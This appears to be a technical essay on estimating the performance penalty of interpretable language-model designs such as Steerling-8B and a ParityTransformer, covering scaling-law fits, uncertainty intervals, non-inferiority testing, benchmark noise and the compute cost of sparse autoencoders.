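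Researchers can write tests that suit small models, so they don't have to wait for larger ones. Mack's group fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer on text in which they had planted an unusual word pair at 1,024 places, to see whether the model's features could help find the documents responsible. To measure recall with the same technique, researchers could plant invented facts in the training text of both models, some ten times and others a thousand times, and then ask about them. Because they would control how often each fact appears, they could see directly whether the constraint makes rare facts harder to learn.

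## Fitting scaling laws to both kinds of model

A developer planning a large interpretable model needs to know the performance penalty at a size nobody has tried. The usual method is to train a series of small models of each kind, fit a scaling law to each series, and extrapolate both. Madsen and colleagues did this for Steerling-8B and concluded that the penalty stays small as models grow. That conclusion depends on the difference between two extrapolated curves, and the error in either curve can easily exceed it.

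### The procedure

1. Choose several compute budgets and run an IsoFLOP sweep for each family at every budget. Both families should use the same budgets, and the interpretable model's FLOPs should include its extra layers.
2. For each family and budget, fit a parabola to the losses: L = a(log N − log N*)² + L*. N* is the best model size at that budget and L* is the loss there. Under the Chinchilla formula the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola is accurate only near its minimum. The model sizes should therefore lie fairly close to N*, on both sides.
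3. Plot the minima against compute on logarithmic axes and fit straight lines through them. The slopes are exponents that describe how fast the best size grows and how fast the lowest loss falls. The line for the loss leaves out the irreducible loss, so far enough out it will predict losses that are too low.
4. Fit L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all of a family's runs at once, which gives an estimate of the irreducible loss E. The fitting program can get stuck on a poor solution, so researchers start it from a grid of different values and keep the best result.
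5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap: resample the data with replacement, refit everything, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 90 percent of the estimates form the 90 percent interval.
6. Train a larger model of each kind, leave both out of the fits, and compare their losses with the predictions.

### Gaps that look alike in small models

Suppose the dense family's best loss at compute C is L(C) = E + aC^(−b). The interpretable family's loss could relate to it in at least three ways:

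constant loss gap: L(C) + Δ

constant compute multiplier m: L(C/m)

changed exponent: E + a′C^(−b′)

If the two scaling laws differ only by a constant multiplier, the gap in nats shrinks as both models improve. If their exponents differ, the ratio of the two reducible losses keeps rising or falling, and the curves may cross.

The table illustrates these, assuming that the dense family follows Hoffmann's published constants, with a loss of 2.99 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and that the interpretable family has a loss 0.10 nats higher at that budget.

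| Relationship | Gap at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Gap at 10²⁰ | Gap at 10²⁵ | Compute multiplier at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss gap | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 25 |
| Constant multiplier | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.012 | 1.6 |
| Exponent b lower by 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| Exponent b higher by 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.048 | −0.010 | 0.7 |

After a tenfold increase in compute, the losses predicted by the constant gap and the lower exponent differ by only 0.007 nats, a quarter of the 1 percent tolerance that Mack's group used to match losses. By 10²⁵ FLOPs, their multipliers are 25 and 4. Distinguishing them with a sweep over a tenfold range would require very precise loss measurements, and the choice between them determines whether the model looks practical.

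### How fitted laws go wrong

Even the best-known scaling law has loosely determined constants. In the refit of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues, the coefficient B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Hoffmann's group had reported an interval about 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets the best model size. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the data from the published figure and gets a width of about 0.045. The narrow interval reappears if every bootstrap refit starts from the original solution, a common shortcut, instead of searching afresh. The central estimate of 0.5 holds up, so the advice to scale parameters and tokens together still stands.

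The search in step 4 can miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei checked it on four published sets of runs, using a method that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. Searching roughly the standard grid gave fitting errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. A better search doesn't always solve the problem, because very different fits may match the data almost equally well. In a synthetic example, two fits had errors within 1 percent of the minimum, but when extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, they differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the near-optimal fits.

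Mistakes in the experiments can change an exponent as well. Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's group disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* traces the disagreement to the last layer's compute, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should have changed with model size. All three distort the results of small models differently from those of large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

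*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbs the parameter counts and finds that Chinchilla's main results survive sizable changes. The results are most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as miscounting every model by the same number of parameters. An interpretable module of fixed size adds about the same number of parameters to a small model as to a large one, so anyone fitting a scaling law has to account for it carefully.

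### Steerling's concept module

Before scoring the possible tokens, Steerling-8B splits the last layer's vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. A small network gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of their learned vectors, weighted by those scores. The part u is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts learned during training. The residual ε is what remains. Since the final matrix is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

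The labels come from Atlas, a pipeline that Madsen's group built to tag passages of text. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so the model is trained on the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − Π(1 − score at token t)

Early in pretraining, the model uses the correct labels instead of its own scores, then gradually relies more on its own scores. Other training objectives push u to capture what the labelled concepts miss without duplicating them. Training also randomly drops some of ε to reduce the model's reliance on it. Atlas tags the text by running a 600-million-parameter network over 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs at the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. The scaling comparison leaves out this compute, which is equal to 2 percent of Steerling's training compute.

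Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, so the finished model's final matrix receives the same vector as it would in an ordinary transformer. The module therefore makes h readable without limiting what h can contain, and any loss of capability has to come from the training objectives and the compute the module uses. One would expect such a design to have a small penalty.

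A stricter version lost much more performance. When Madsen's group removed the residual, ε, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its loss was higher throughout training. Its HellaSwag score levelled off around 31 percent instead of 36. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half its margin over chance. The group kept the residual for this reason.

This weakens Guide Labs' December 2025 claim of a "fixed tax", which was based on three model sizes per family and a design with no residual. The curves with and without concepts almost overlapped in that work, which is hard to reconcile with the later ablation. One possible explanation is that the later model compressed its unlabelled concepts into a smaller matrix, which left more for the residual to carry.

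### What the sweeps found

Madsen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to four families: autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models like Steerling, each with and without the concept module. They trained four to six model sizes at each of four budgets. The loss exponent in the table is the slope from step 3, so a more negative number means loss falls faster.

| Family | Budgets, FLOPs | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss | 90% interval |
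|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

They describe the result as a "small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax". This offset is a shift in the exponents, so the loss gap changes with compute. The fitted slopes differ by enough to matter, and their 90 percent intervals don't overlap for either pair. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio of the concept models' loss to the plain models' by 2.3 percent in the autoregressive pair and 4.3 percent in the diffusion pair. A web summary of the work by Madsen and colleagues incorrectly describes the slopes as the same and the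 gap as small and constant.

Taken literally, these fits mean that the interpretable models will overtake the ordinary ones. Suppose an autoregressive concept model's loss is 5 percent higher than the plain model's at some budget. After compute grows by a factor r, the two are equal when

1.05 × r^(−0.070) = r^(−0.060)

so r = 1.05^(1/0.01), or about 130. If the 5 percent gap were at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the curves would cross at 1.3 × 10²², which is only a sixth of what Steerling used. The answer is extremely sensitive to the exponents. If they differed by 0.014, the most that their intervals allow, the crossover would come after 33 times more compute. If they differed by 0.005, the least, it would take 17,000 times more.

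The irreducible losses also imply, wrongly, that with unlimited compute the autoregressive concept model would be 0.66 nats better than the plain one and would give the correct token almost twice the probability. The trained concept model computes its predictions from h just as a plain transformer does, so a plain transformer with the same weights would have the same loss. Concept labels might help a model learn faster, but they can't lower its irreducible loss.

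The more likely explanation is that the runs cover too narrow a range of compute to determine the limit. Madsen's group describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude, but the budgets span a factor of 17 for the plain families and 31 for the concept families, and these ranges overlap by a factor of about ten. The published intervals also changed between versions of the report. In the June 2026 version, Madsen and colleagues gave a range of 0.61 to 1.36 for the autoregressive concept family's irreducible loss, entirely below the plain family's range. The August version has the same central estimate, but its interval is wide enough to overlap slightly with the plain family's.

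Even the August intervals are probably too narrow, including those for the loss exponents. A parabola has three adjustable numbers, so when it is fitted to only four to six points, it follows some of the noise. The leftover errors are typically half as large as the true noise with four points, and about 70 percent as large with six. The bootstrap for the exponents resamples these errors, so it understates the noise. If the intervals were doubled to allow for this, those for the two autoregressive exponents would just touch, but those for the diffusion exponents would still not overlap. The points also aren't independent, because one long training run can supply points at several budgets.

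The exponents for the best model size show how loosely four budgets determine a slope. Adding concepts raised this exponent from 0.528 to 0.621 in the autoregressive pair and lowered it from 0.632 to 0.503 in the diffusion pair. (An appendix to the August version gives the last figure as 0.686 in its text, which would reverse the direction of the change.)

### Where the steeper slope comes from

Madsen's group attribute the steeper slope to the concept library, which has the same number of concepts at every model size. They don't claim that concepts make large models better. The smallest backbone has 9.2 million parameters, and adding the module brings the total to 82.8 million, so the module makes up 89 percent of that model, compared with about 4 percent of Steerling-8B. The module therefore raises the small models' losses most, which steepens the line.

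We can check part of this explanation with their FLOP formula. By that formula, the smallest concept model uses 2.9 times as much compute per token as its plain counterpart. The ratio falls to 1.31 at 200 million parameters, 1.14 at 800 million and 1.04 at 5 billion. On a fixed compute budget, a small concept model therefore trains on many fewer tokens. If the best backbone grows from about 200 million to 800 million parameters over the shared budgets, this effect explains about a third of the autoregressive pair's difference in slope. Small models may also make poor use of so many concepts, as Madsen's group suggest, but the sweep doesn't isolate that effect.

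If the explanation is correct, the gap should shrink at first and then level off once the library is a negligible part of the model. The remaining gap is the penalty a developer of a large model would face, and it can't be determined from these small models. Growing the library in proportion to the backbone would remove most of the distortion. Adding a plain model with the same extra layers but no concept labels would also help, because it would separate the effect of the labels from that of the added compute.

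The mismatched budgets don't explain the concept models' steeper slope. A straight line fitted to a curve with an irreducible loss gets flatter at higher budgets, where less of the loss is reducible. With Hoffmann's constants, the slope is about −0.062 in the middle of the plain families' range and −0.057 in the middle of the concept families' range. The mismatch alone would therefore give the concept models the flatter line, so it probably hides some of the difference in slope.

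Two of the problems that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* identifies may affect these sweeps. One is that the FLOP formula leaves out the last layer, the matrix that scores the vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. For the smallest plain model, that matrix uses about 190 million FLOPs per token in training, more than the 150 million the formula counts for everything else. Including it would lower the smallest concept model's compute ratio from 2.9 to 1.8. The omission affects both models in a pair, so it should distort the individual exponents more than the difference between them.

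The other is tuning. Every run used the same peak learning rate (4 × 10⁻⁴) and batch size, at every backbone size. If the concept module changes the best learning rate, part of the gap between the families comes from tuning, and that part may change with scale.

### The test on Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B was the larger model left out of the fits. It took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train, 246 times the largest budget in the sweep. Its measured loss was 2.72, compared with predictions of 2.61 from the joint formula in step 4 and 2.25 from the straight line in step 3.

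This is good evidence for including an irreducible loss. Both methods used the same small concept models, but the straight line missed by 0.47 nats and the joint formula by 0.11. The test also undermines the crossover calculation, because its exponents of −0.060 and −0.070 come from the same kind of straight-line fit.

An error of 0.11 nats is still large compared with the effect under study. Subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.94 leaves a predicted reducible loss of 0.67 and an actual one of 0.78. The published fits imply that reducible loss falls with compute roughly as C^(−0.14), so Steerling did about as well as the formula predicts for a model with a third of its compute. An error that size could easily mask an interpretability penalty equivalent to a factor of two or three in compute.

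The test was also imperfect because Steerling and the small models were trained differently. The small models were trained on ordinary web text, with the share of masked tokens drawn uniformly from a wide range. Steerling was trained on a mixture that included synthetic text, code and mathematics, and its share of masked tokens rose over most of training. These differences could have raised or lowered Steerling's loss, so some of the prediction's accuracy may be luck.

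More importantly, the test doesn't measure the gap. Madsen's group report no plain diffusion model trained at the same scale on the same data, so there is no plain loss to compare with Steerling's. The fit for the plain family can't replace the missing model, because its estimated irreducible loss, 2.66, is almost certainly too high. That is only 0.06 nats below Steerling's measured loss, so if it were correct, no plain model of any size could beat Steerling by more than 0.06 nats. If the true value were 2.84, the upper end of the estimate's interval, Steerling would already be better than every possible plain model.

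For diffusion models, the estimated irreducible loss also depends on how one averages loss over different amounts of masking. Madsen's group tried four methods on the same plain diffusion models, and the estimates ranged from 1.91 to 3.35 for the irreducible loss and from −0.071 to −0.039 for the loss exponent. They use the same method for both models in each pair, which keeps the comparison fair. But a different method could change the size of the gap between them, because loss falls much faster with compute when few tokens are masked than when most are.

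The performance penalty may also depend on how long a model is trained, so comparing models only by total compute could miss part of it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that quantizing a model after training degrades it more when it was trained on more tokens. Steerling was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, much more than the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20. If the penalty from interpretability constraints grows the same way, the gap between compute-optimal models will underestimate the penalty for a model trained that long. Comparing both kinds of model at one size and several token counts would test this.

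### Benchmarks and the comparison with other models

Predicting benchmark scores is harder than predicting loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) found that scores followed a predictable trend in only a minority of the cases it examined. Steerling's training is an example. In small experiments, gradually raising the share of masked tokens gave a slightly lower loss than keeping it evenly spread, so Madsen's group used it for the full run. Around the midpoint, scores began to decline on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. MMLU eventually lost about a quarter of its peak score while the validation loss held roughly steady. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with evenly spread masking and a better mixture of text, then raised MMLU from about 30 to 46 percent. The diffusion recipe caused this decline, so it would be wrong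 to count it as a penalty for interpretability.

The same difficulty affects the comparison with other companies' models. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks and Madsen and colleagues' estimates of compute relative to Steerling. The last column is recalculated from their scores.

| Model | Training compute | GSM8K | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
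| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling's average is 11 percent below the mean of the other six models, consistent with the claimed gap of roughly 10 percent. Its average exceeds those of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and without that test it has the lowest average of the seven. Steerling scored 14.0 on GSM8K, about the same as those two models, before it trained on the final 150 billion tokens, which included a large set of mathematics problems.

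LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model of about the same size. It used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher on average. The two models score almost the same on HellaSwag (70.5 and 70.3), but LLaDA leads by almost 20 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K. A uniform effect of the concept module would probably not produce such uneven gaps. Differences in training data and the masking problem are plausible causes, though the module could also have hurt particularly knowledge and mathematics.

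The shortfall is larger after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Madsen's group report an average of 33.6 for Steerling on a different set of six benchmarks, while the five other tuned models they list average 45.4. Steerling's average is therefore 26 percent lower. The tuning data also differ, but the 10 percent figure doesn't describe the tuned model's shortfall.

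### A stronger test of the gap

Fitting the existing sweeps differently could answer the question better. Both autoregressive families are trained on the same text, and the finished concept model is a plain transformer with a readable last layer, so it is reasonable to fit both at once with a single irreducible loss and let only the other constants differ. If the shared fit is almost as good as the separate ones, the data don't support the apparent improvement in irreducible loss from 1.857 to 1.193. The diffusion pair can be fitted the same way. For an architecture that does restrict what the model can compute, such as the version of Steerling without a residual, the fit should allow the interpretable family a higher irreducible loss but not a lower one.

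The gap also needs to be measured directly at a larger size, not just extrapolated from a curve. Training a plain model and a concept model, each with ten times the largest compute budget in the sweep, would together take about 8 percent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. If both models trained on the same text with separately tuned learning rates, the difference in their losses would show whether the gap had closed, levelled off or grown.

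## Telling a small cost from noise

In the earlier example, the dense and constrained models both scored 70 percent on 1,000 questions, with 120 flipped answers, so the measured loss of performance was zero. But another 1,000 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result, and these data can't rule out that the constrained model is really 1.8 points worse.

The usual significance test would find "no significant difference" here. It assumes the two models are equally good and rejects that assumption only if the observed difference would be unlikely under it. A small experiment rarely provides enough evidence to do so, so testing on too few questions makes almost any constraint seem harmless to performance.

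A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest performance loss they would treat as negligible, and assumes that the true loss is at least that big. They reject this assumption only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. A model that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 5 percent of the time. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test as suited to a model with advantages, such as better interpretability, that its scores don't capture.

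The two tests can disagree. Suppose the interpretable model scores 2 points lower on 1,000 questions, and only one of the two models is right on 200 of them. The difference is not significant (p = 0.16), but the interval runs from 0.3 points better to 4.3 points worse, so the model fails any margin below 4.3 points. A very small loss could also be statistically significant and still pass a one-point margin. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points in *When LLMs get significantly worse*.

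Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, or they can pick one that the model happens to pass. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks but acknowledges that it was chosen after seeing the data. Singh also examined 1,707 comparisons from public records and found that about 71 percent had too few questions either to show equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference.

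### How many questions a one-point margin takes

If two models with accuracy p each answer a separate set of N questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/N). With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is 2.2 points.

When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance. For two models of about equal accuracy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy becomes √(d/N), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and N is the number of questions. With d at 20 percent and N at about 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 points.

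The number of questions needed for a non-inferiority test is then

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/(m − δ)²

m is the margin and δ is the true loss. The 1.645 sets the one-sided 5 percent level, and the 0.842 sets the power, or chance of passing, at 80 percent. With d at 20 percent, a one-point margin and no true loss, N is about 12,400. If the true loss is half a point, N rises to about 49,500.

The number of questions needed depends more on the disagreement rate than on how hard the benchmark is. For compressed models, Singh found a typical disagreement rate of 14 percent on MMLU and 5 percent on GPQA, a harder test. A two-point margin therefore takes 2,164 MMLU questions but 749 GPQA questions. Models trained separately disagree more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to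 p(1−p). Near 50 percent accuracy, that means a disagreement rate of about 25 percent, which would raise the 12,400 questions to 15,500.

Singh applies the same formula to a stricter test, in which the new model must be neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. An equally good model can fail this test in either direction, so with Singh's question counts it would pass only 60 percent of the time, not 80. Reaching 80 percent takes 39 percent more questions. Singh's counts are correct for interpretable models, where only a loss matters.

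These formulas also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that grouping the questions by passage to account for this tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. A paired comparison should group the differences by passage too.

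### Noise from answers, prompts and training runs

A language model that samples its answers can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to 8, and that adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

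Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its likeliest answer. A question the model would get right 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40 percent becomes one it always gets wrong. This can increase the variation between questions, which averaging can't remove. Kübler and colleagues note that even at temperature zero, rounding errors can change an answer depending on the hardware or the other requests the machine is processing.

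Prompts and marking rules can matter more than any of this. Singh raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its output. Both models need the same prompt and marking rule, and it is worth checking that the gap holds under a few alternatives.

Retraining a model with a new random seed changes the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. Repeating the test on the same trained models can't show how much this would change the result. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between repeated runs of models with about 51 million active parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Changing only the initial weights gave 0.0076 and changing only the data order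 gave 0.0072, so fixing one of them removes little of the noise. *SPICE* (2026) cites standard deviations of up to 0.011 in a related study of 134-million-parameter models.

Loss seems to vary less in large, long runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter MoE three times each on a trillion tokens. Final loss varied between repeats by at most about 0.06 percent, or roughly 0.001 nats at a loss of 2. Benchmark scores varied much more. The range on MMLU was about 0.6 points for the MoE and 1.3 points for the smaller model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, it was about 3 points for both.

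This limits how much extra test questions can help. Suppose retraining changes a benchmark score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is plausible for MMLU given those ranges. With one run of each model, the difference has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, however many questions the test has. Even if the scores tied, the architecture could still cause a loss of 1.2 points, so ruling out a one-point loss takes several training runs. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore this problem because they won't be using retrained versions.

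### Which benchmarks can separate small models

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well 30 benchmarks distinguish between models. Their "signal" is the largest difference in score between any two models trained with a similar compute budget. Their "noise" is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints saved during its training. They divide both by the average score.

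They used checkpoints because these take no extra training. To check whether checkpoints could substitute for separate runs, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, one model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

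The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models on some of the benchmarks. It also shows how often 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of training datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. Guessing would match the order 50 percent of the time. "Bits per byte" replaces accuracy with the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer.

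| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, accuracy | Same ranking, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

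At this scale, accuracy on the two mathematics tests is no better than chance for choosing between datasets. Bits per byte works much better, because models that can't solve a problem may still differ in the probability they give the correct solution. It is a good measure for small interpretable models, but a model can give a correct answer a fairly high probability without ever producing it, so accuracy is still needed once models are large enough. The ratios also come from models that differ in training data, and an architectural constraint might affect different tasks.

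Heineman's group also found that 16 of MMLU's subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. A researcher who drops noisy subjects should choose them using dense models only. Otherwise they might remove the subjects where the constraint hurts performance most.

### What 0.01 nats does to the compute multiplier

Suppose an interpretable model's loss is 0.05 nats higher than the dense baseline's at equal compute, and repeated runs of either model have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. With one run of each, the gap has a standard error of 0.014 nats and a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.073 nats. The table converts the gap and its interval to compute multipliers using the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues.

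| Baseline loss | Multiplier at the measured gap | 90% range, one run of each | 90% range, four runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 3.3 |

These ranges cover only the noise between runs. Uncertainty about the scaling law, which bootstrap intervals partly capture, comes on top.

A researcher can also set a non-inferiority margin in compute. Ruling out a compute multiplier above 1.1 with 80 percent power, when the true gap is zero, would take about 4 runs of each model at a baseline loss of 3.0, but about 60 at a loss of 2.0. Sixty is probably too many, since models that reach such a low loss tend to be large and trained for longer, and their losses may vary between runs by much less than 0.01 nats.

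*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalence test of this kind on two variants of a 131-million-parameter transformer. With three seeds per variant, the test showed that their losses were within 0.01 nats of each other (p = 0.003). Under Hoffmann's constants, that margin corresponds to 5 or 6 percent of training compute. So a few runs can be enough if the models are small and the noise is low.

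### Reporting the best of many variants

Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally good versions of an interpretable architecture once each and reports the best. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.01 nats, the best run's loss will on average be 0.019 nats lower than a typical run's, by luck alone. A baseline trained once has no such advantage, so the comparison would hide a real gap of 0.019 nats. That gap is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.1 at a baseline loss of 3.0, or 1.5 at a loss of 2.0.

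When the difference between two models is small, changing the random seed can change which one comes out ahead. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new design with a standard transformer at 191 million parameters. The new design's loss was 0.0047 nats lower with the first seed, 0.0011 higher with the second and 0.0064 lower with the third. At 374 million parameters, its loss was 0.023 and 0.026 nats lower with the two seeds tested, which is much more convincing evidence of a real difference.

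The best setting in a learning-rate sweep may also just have had the luckiest run. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fit a smooth surface to the losses from all the learning rates and batch sizes they tried, and take the surface's lowest point instead of the lowest single result.

One remedy for selection is a stricter statistical test. The study of quantized code models covers 24 files, and it corrects for all 276 possible pairs when testing pairs picked after seeing the results. A simpler remedy is to retrain the winning variant and the baseline with new seeds and report only those runs. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared two amounts of data repetition with six seeds, then repeated the comparison with six new ones. The difference in loss was 0.524 the first time and 0.509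 the second.

Sengupta shows how to test several components without many runs. Five optional components give 32 possible combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16, twice each, so that all 32 runs contributed to the estimate for every component. The standard error of each estimate was 0.0013 nats, compared with 0.0036 for an ordinary comparison with two runs on each side. One component, a gate on the attention output, lowered the loss by 0.019 nats when added alone to the plain model in one seed. Averaged over the combinations, it made no detectable difference. Noise is unlikely to explain a change of 0.019, so the gate's benefit probably depends on what else is in the model. Because Sengupta tested only half the combinations, each component's estimate also includes any joint effect of the other four.

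The same design would suit an interpretable architecture with several constraints, such as weight sparsity, activation sparsity and a bottleneck.

### What a small laboratory can afford

Tuning should usually come before extra seeds. *SPICE* trained each configuration once and used the saved compute to tune hyperparameters, which is reasonable because a bad learning rate can raise the loss by far more than 0.01 nats. It also rounded its losses to two decimal places. But a study with one seed per model can't show whether a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 nats is real.

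After tuning, repeating the dense baseline often improves the comparison for the least compute. The large ParityTransformer took about eight times as much compute to train as its dense baseline, so four more baseline runs would take half as much as one more ParityTransformer run. At that ratio, and if both models are equally noisy, a fixed compute budget gives the most precise comparison when the dense model is run nearly three times as often as the interpretable one.

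A laboratory can use the noise measured on its smallest models as a probably cautious estimate for its larger ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten public training runs at each of five model sizes, so estimating the noise for ordinary transformers requires no new training. An interpretable model may be less stable, so the laboratory still needs to train it with at least a few different seeds.

Training both models with the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed can also help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests an extra training stage on a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the average benchmark score without that stage varied by 0.5 points, but the gain from adding it varied by only 0.2 points. Pairing by seed may help less when the architectures differ, because the same seed then gives the models different initial weights.

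Two other methods need no extra training. The first is to average scores over the last few checkpoints. In Heineman's 30-task average, this raised the agreement between small and large models' rankings from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. The second is to sample more answers per question, which helps short tests most. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to about 7.5 points with ten.

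If the budget is still too small to show that the loss is within a strict margin, the researcher can report the largest loss consistent with the data. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for a possible improvement, using three seeds to rule out a gain of more than 0.0049 nats in one setting. For an interpretable model, the researcher would report an upper limit on the loss gap and the compute multiplier it implies. Publishing every model's answer to every question, as Singh recommends, would let others apply their own margin.

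## Checking what the cost buys

Training a ParityTransformer takes roughly 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an equally good dense model. The extra compute isn't worthwhile if sparse autoencoders make the dense model just as easy to understand, but it may be if they don't. A compute multiplier therefore means little without a measure of the interpretability gained. The fair comparison is with a dense model plus the best post-hoc tools, including the tools' own compute and errors.

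### What the tools for a dense model cost

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on single layers of existing language models. Training each one on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU. At that rate, training one for each of the 24 layers of the large dense baseline in the ParityTransformer experiments would take about 290 A100-hours, or perhaps 100 to 140 hours on the faster H200s that Mack and colleagues used. Based on their measured training speeds, and excluding overheads, the baseline itself takes about 13 H200-hours to train and the ParityTransformer about 106. The dense model with an autoencoder at every layer would therefore need roughly 113 to 153 hours, more than the ParityTransformer. This is probably an overestimate, since one pass through the language model could supply activations to all 24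 autoencoders.

The tools take a smaller share of compute for large models. A dense model trained on a trillion tokens uses 2,000 times as much text as one of these autoencoders. Bigger models need bigger autoencoders, but training the autoencoders would probably still take a small fraction of the total compute, whereas an architecture with a multiplier of eight increases the compute for the whole training run eightfold. A developer can also save compute by studying only a few layers.

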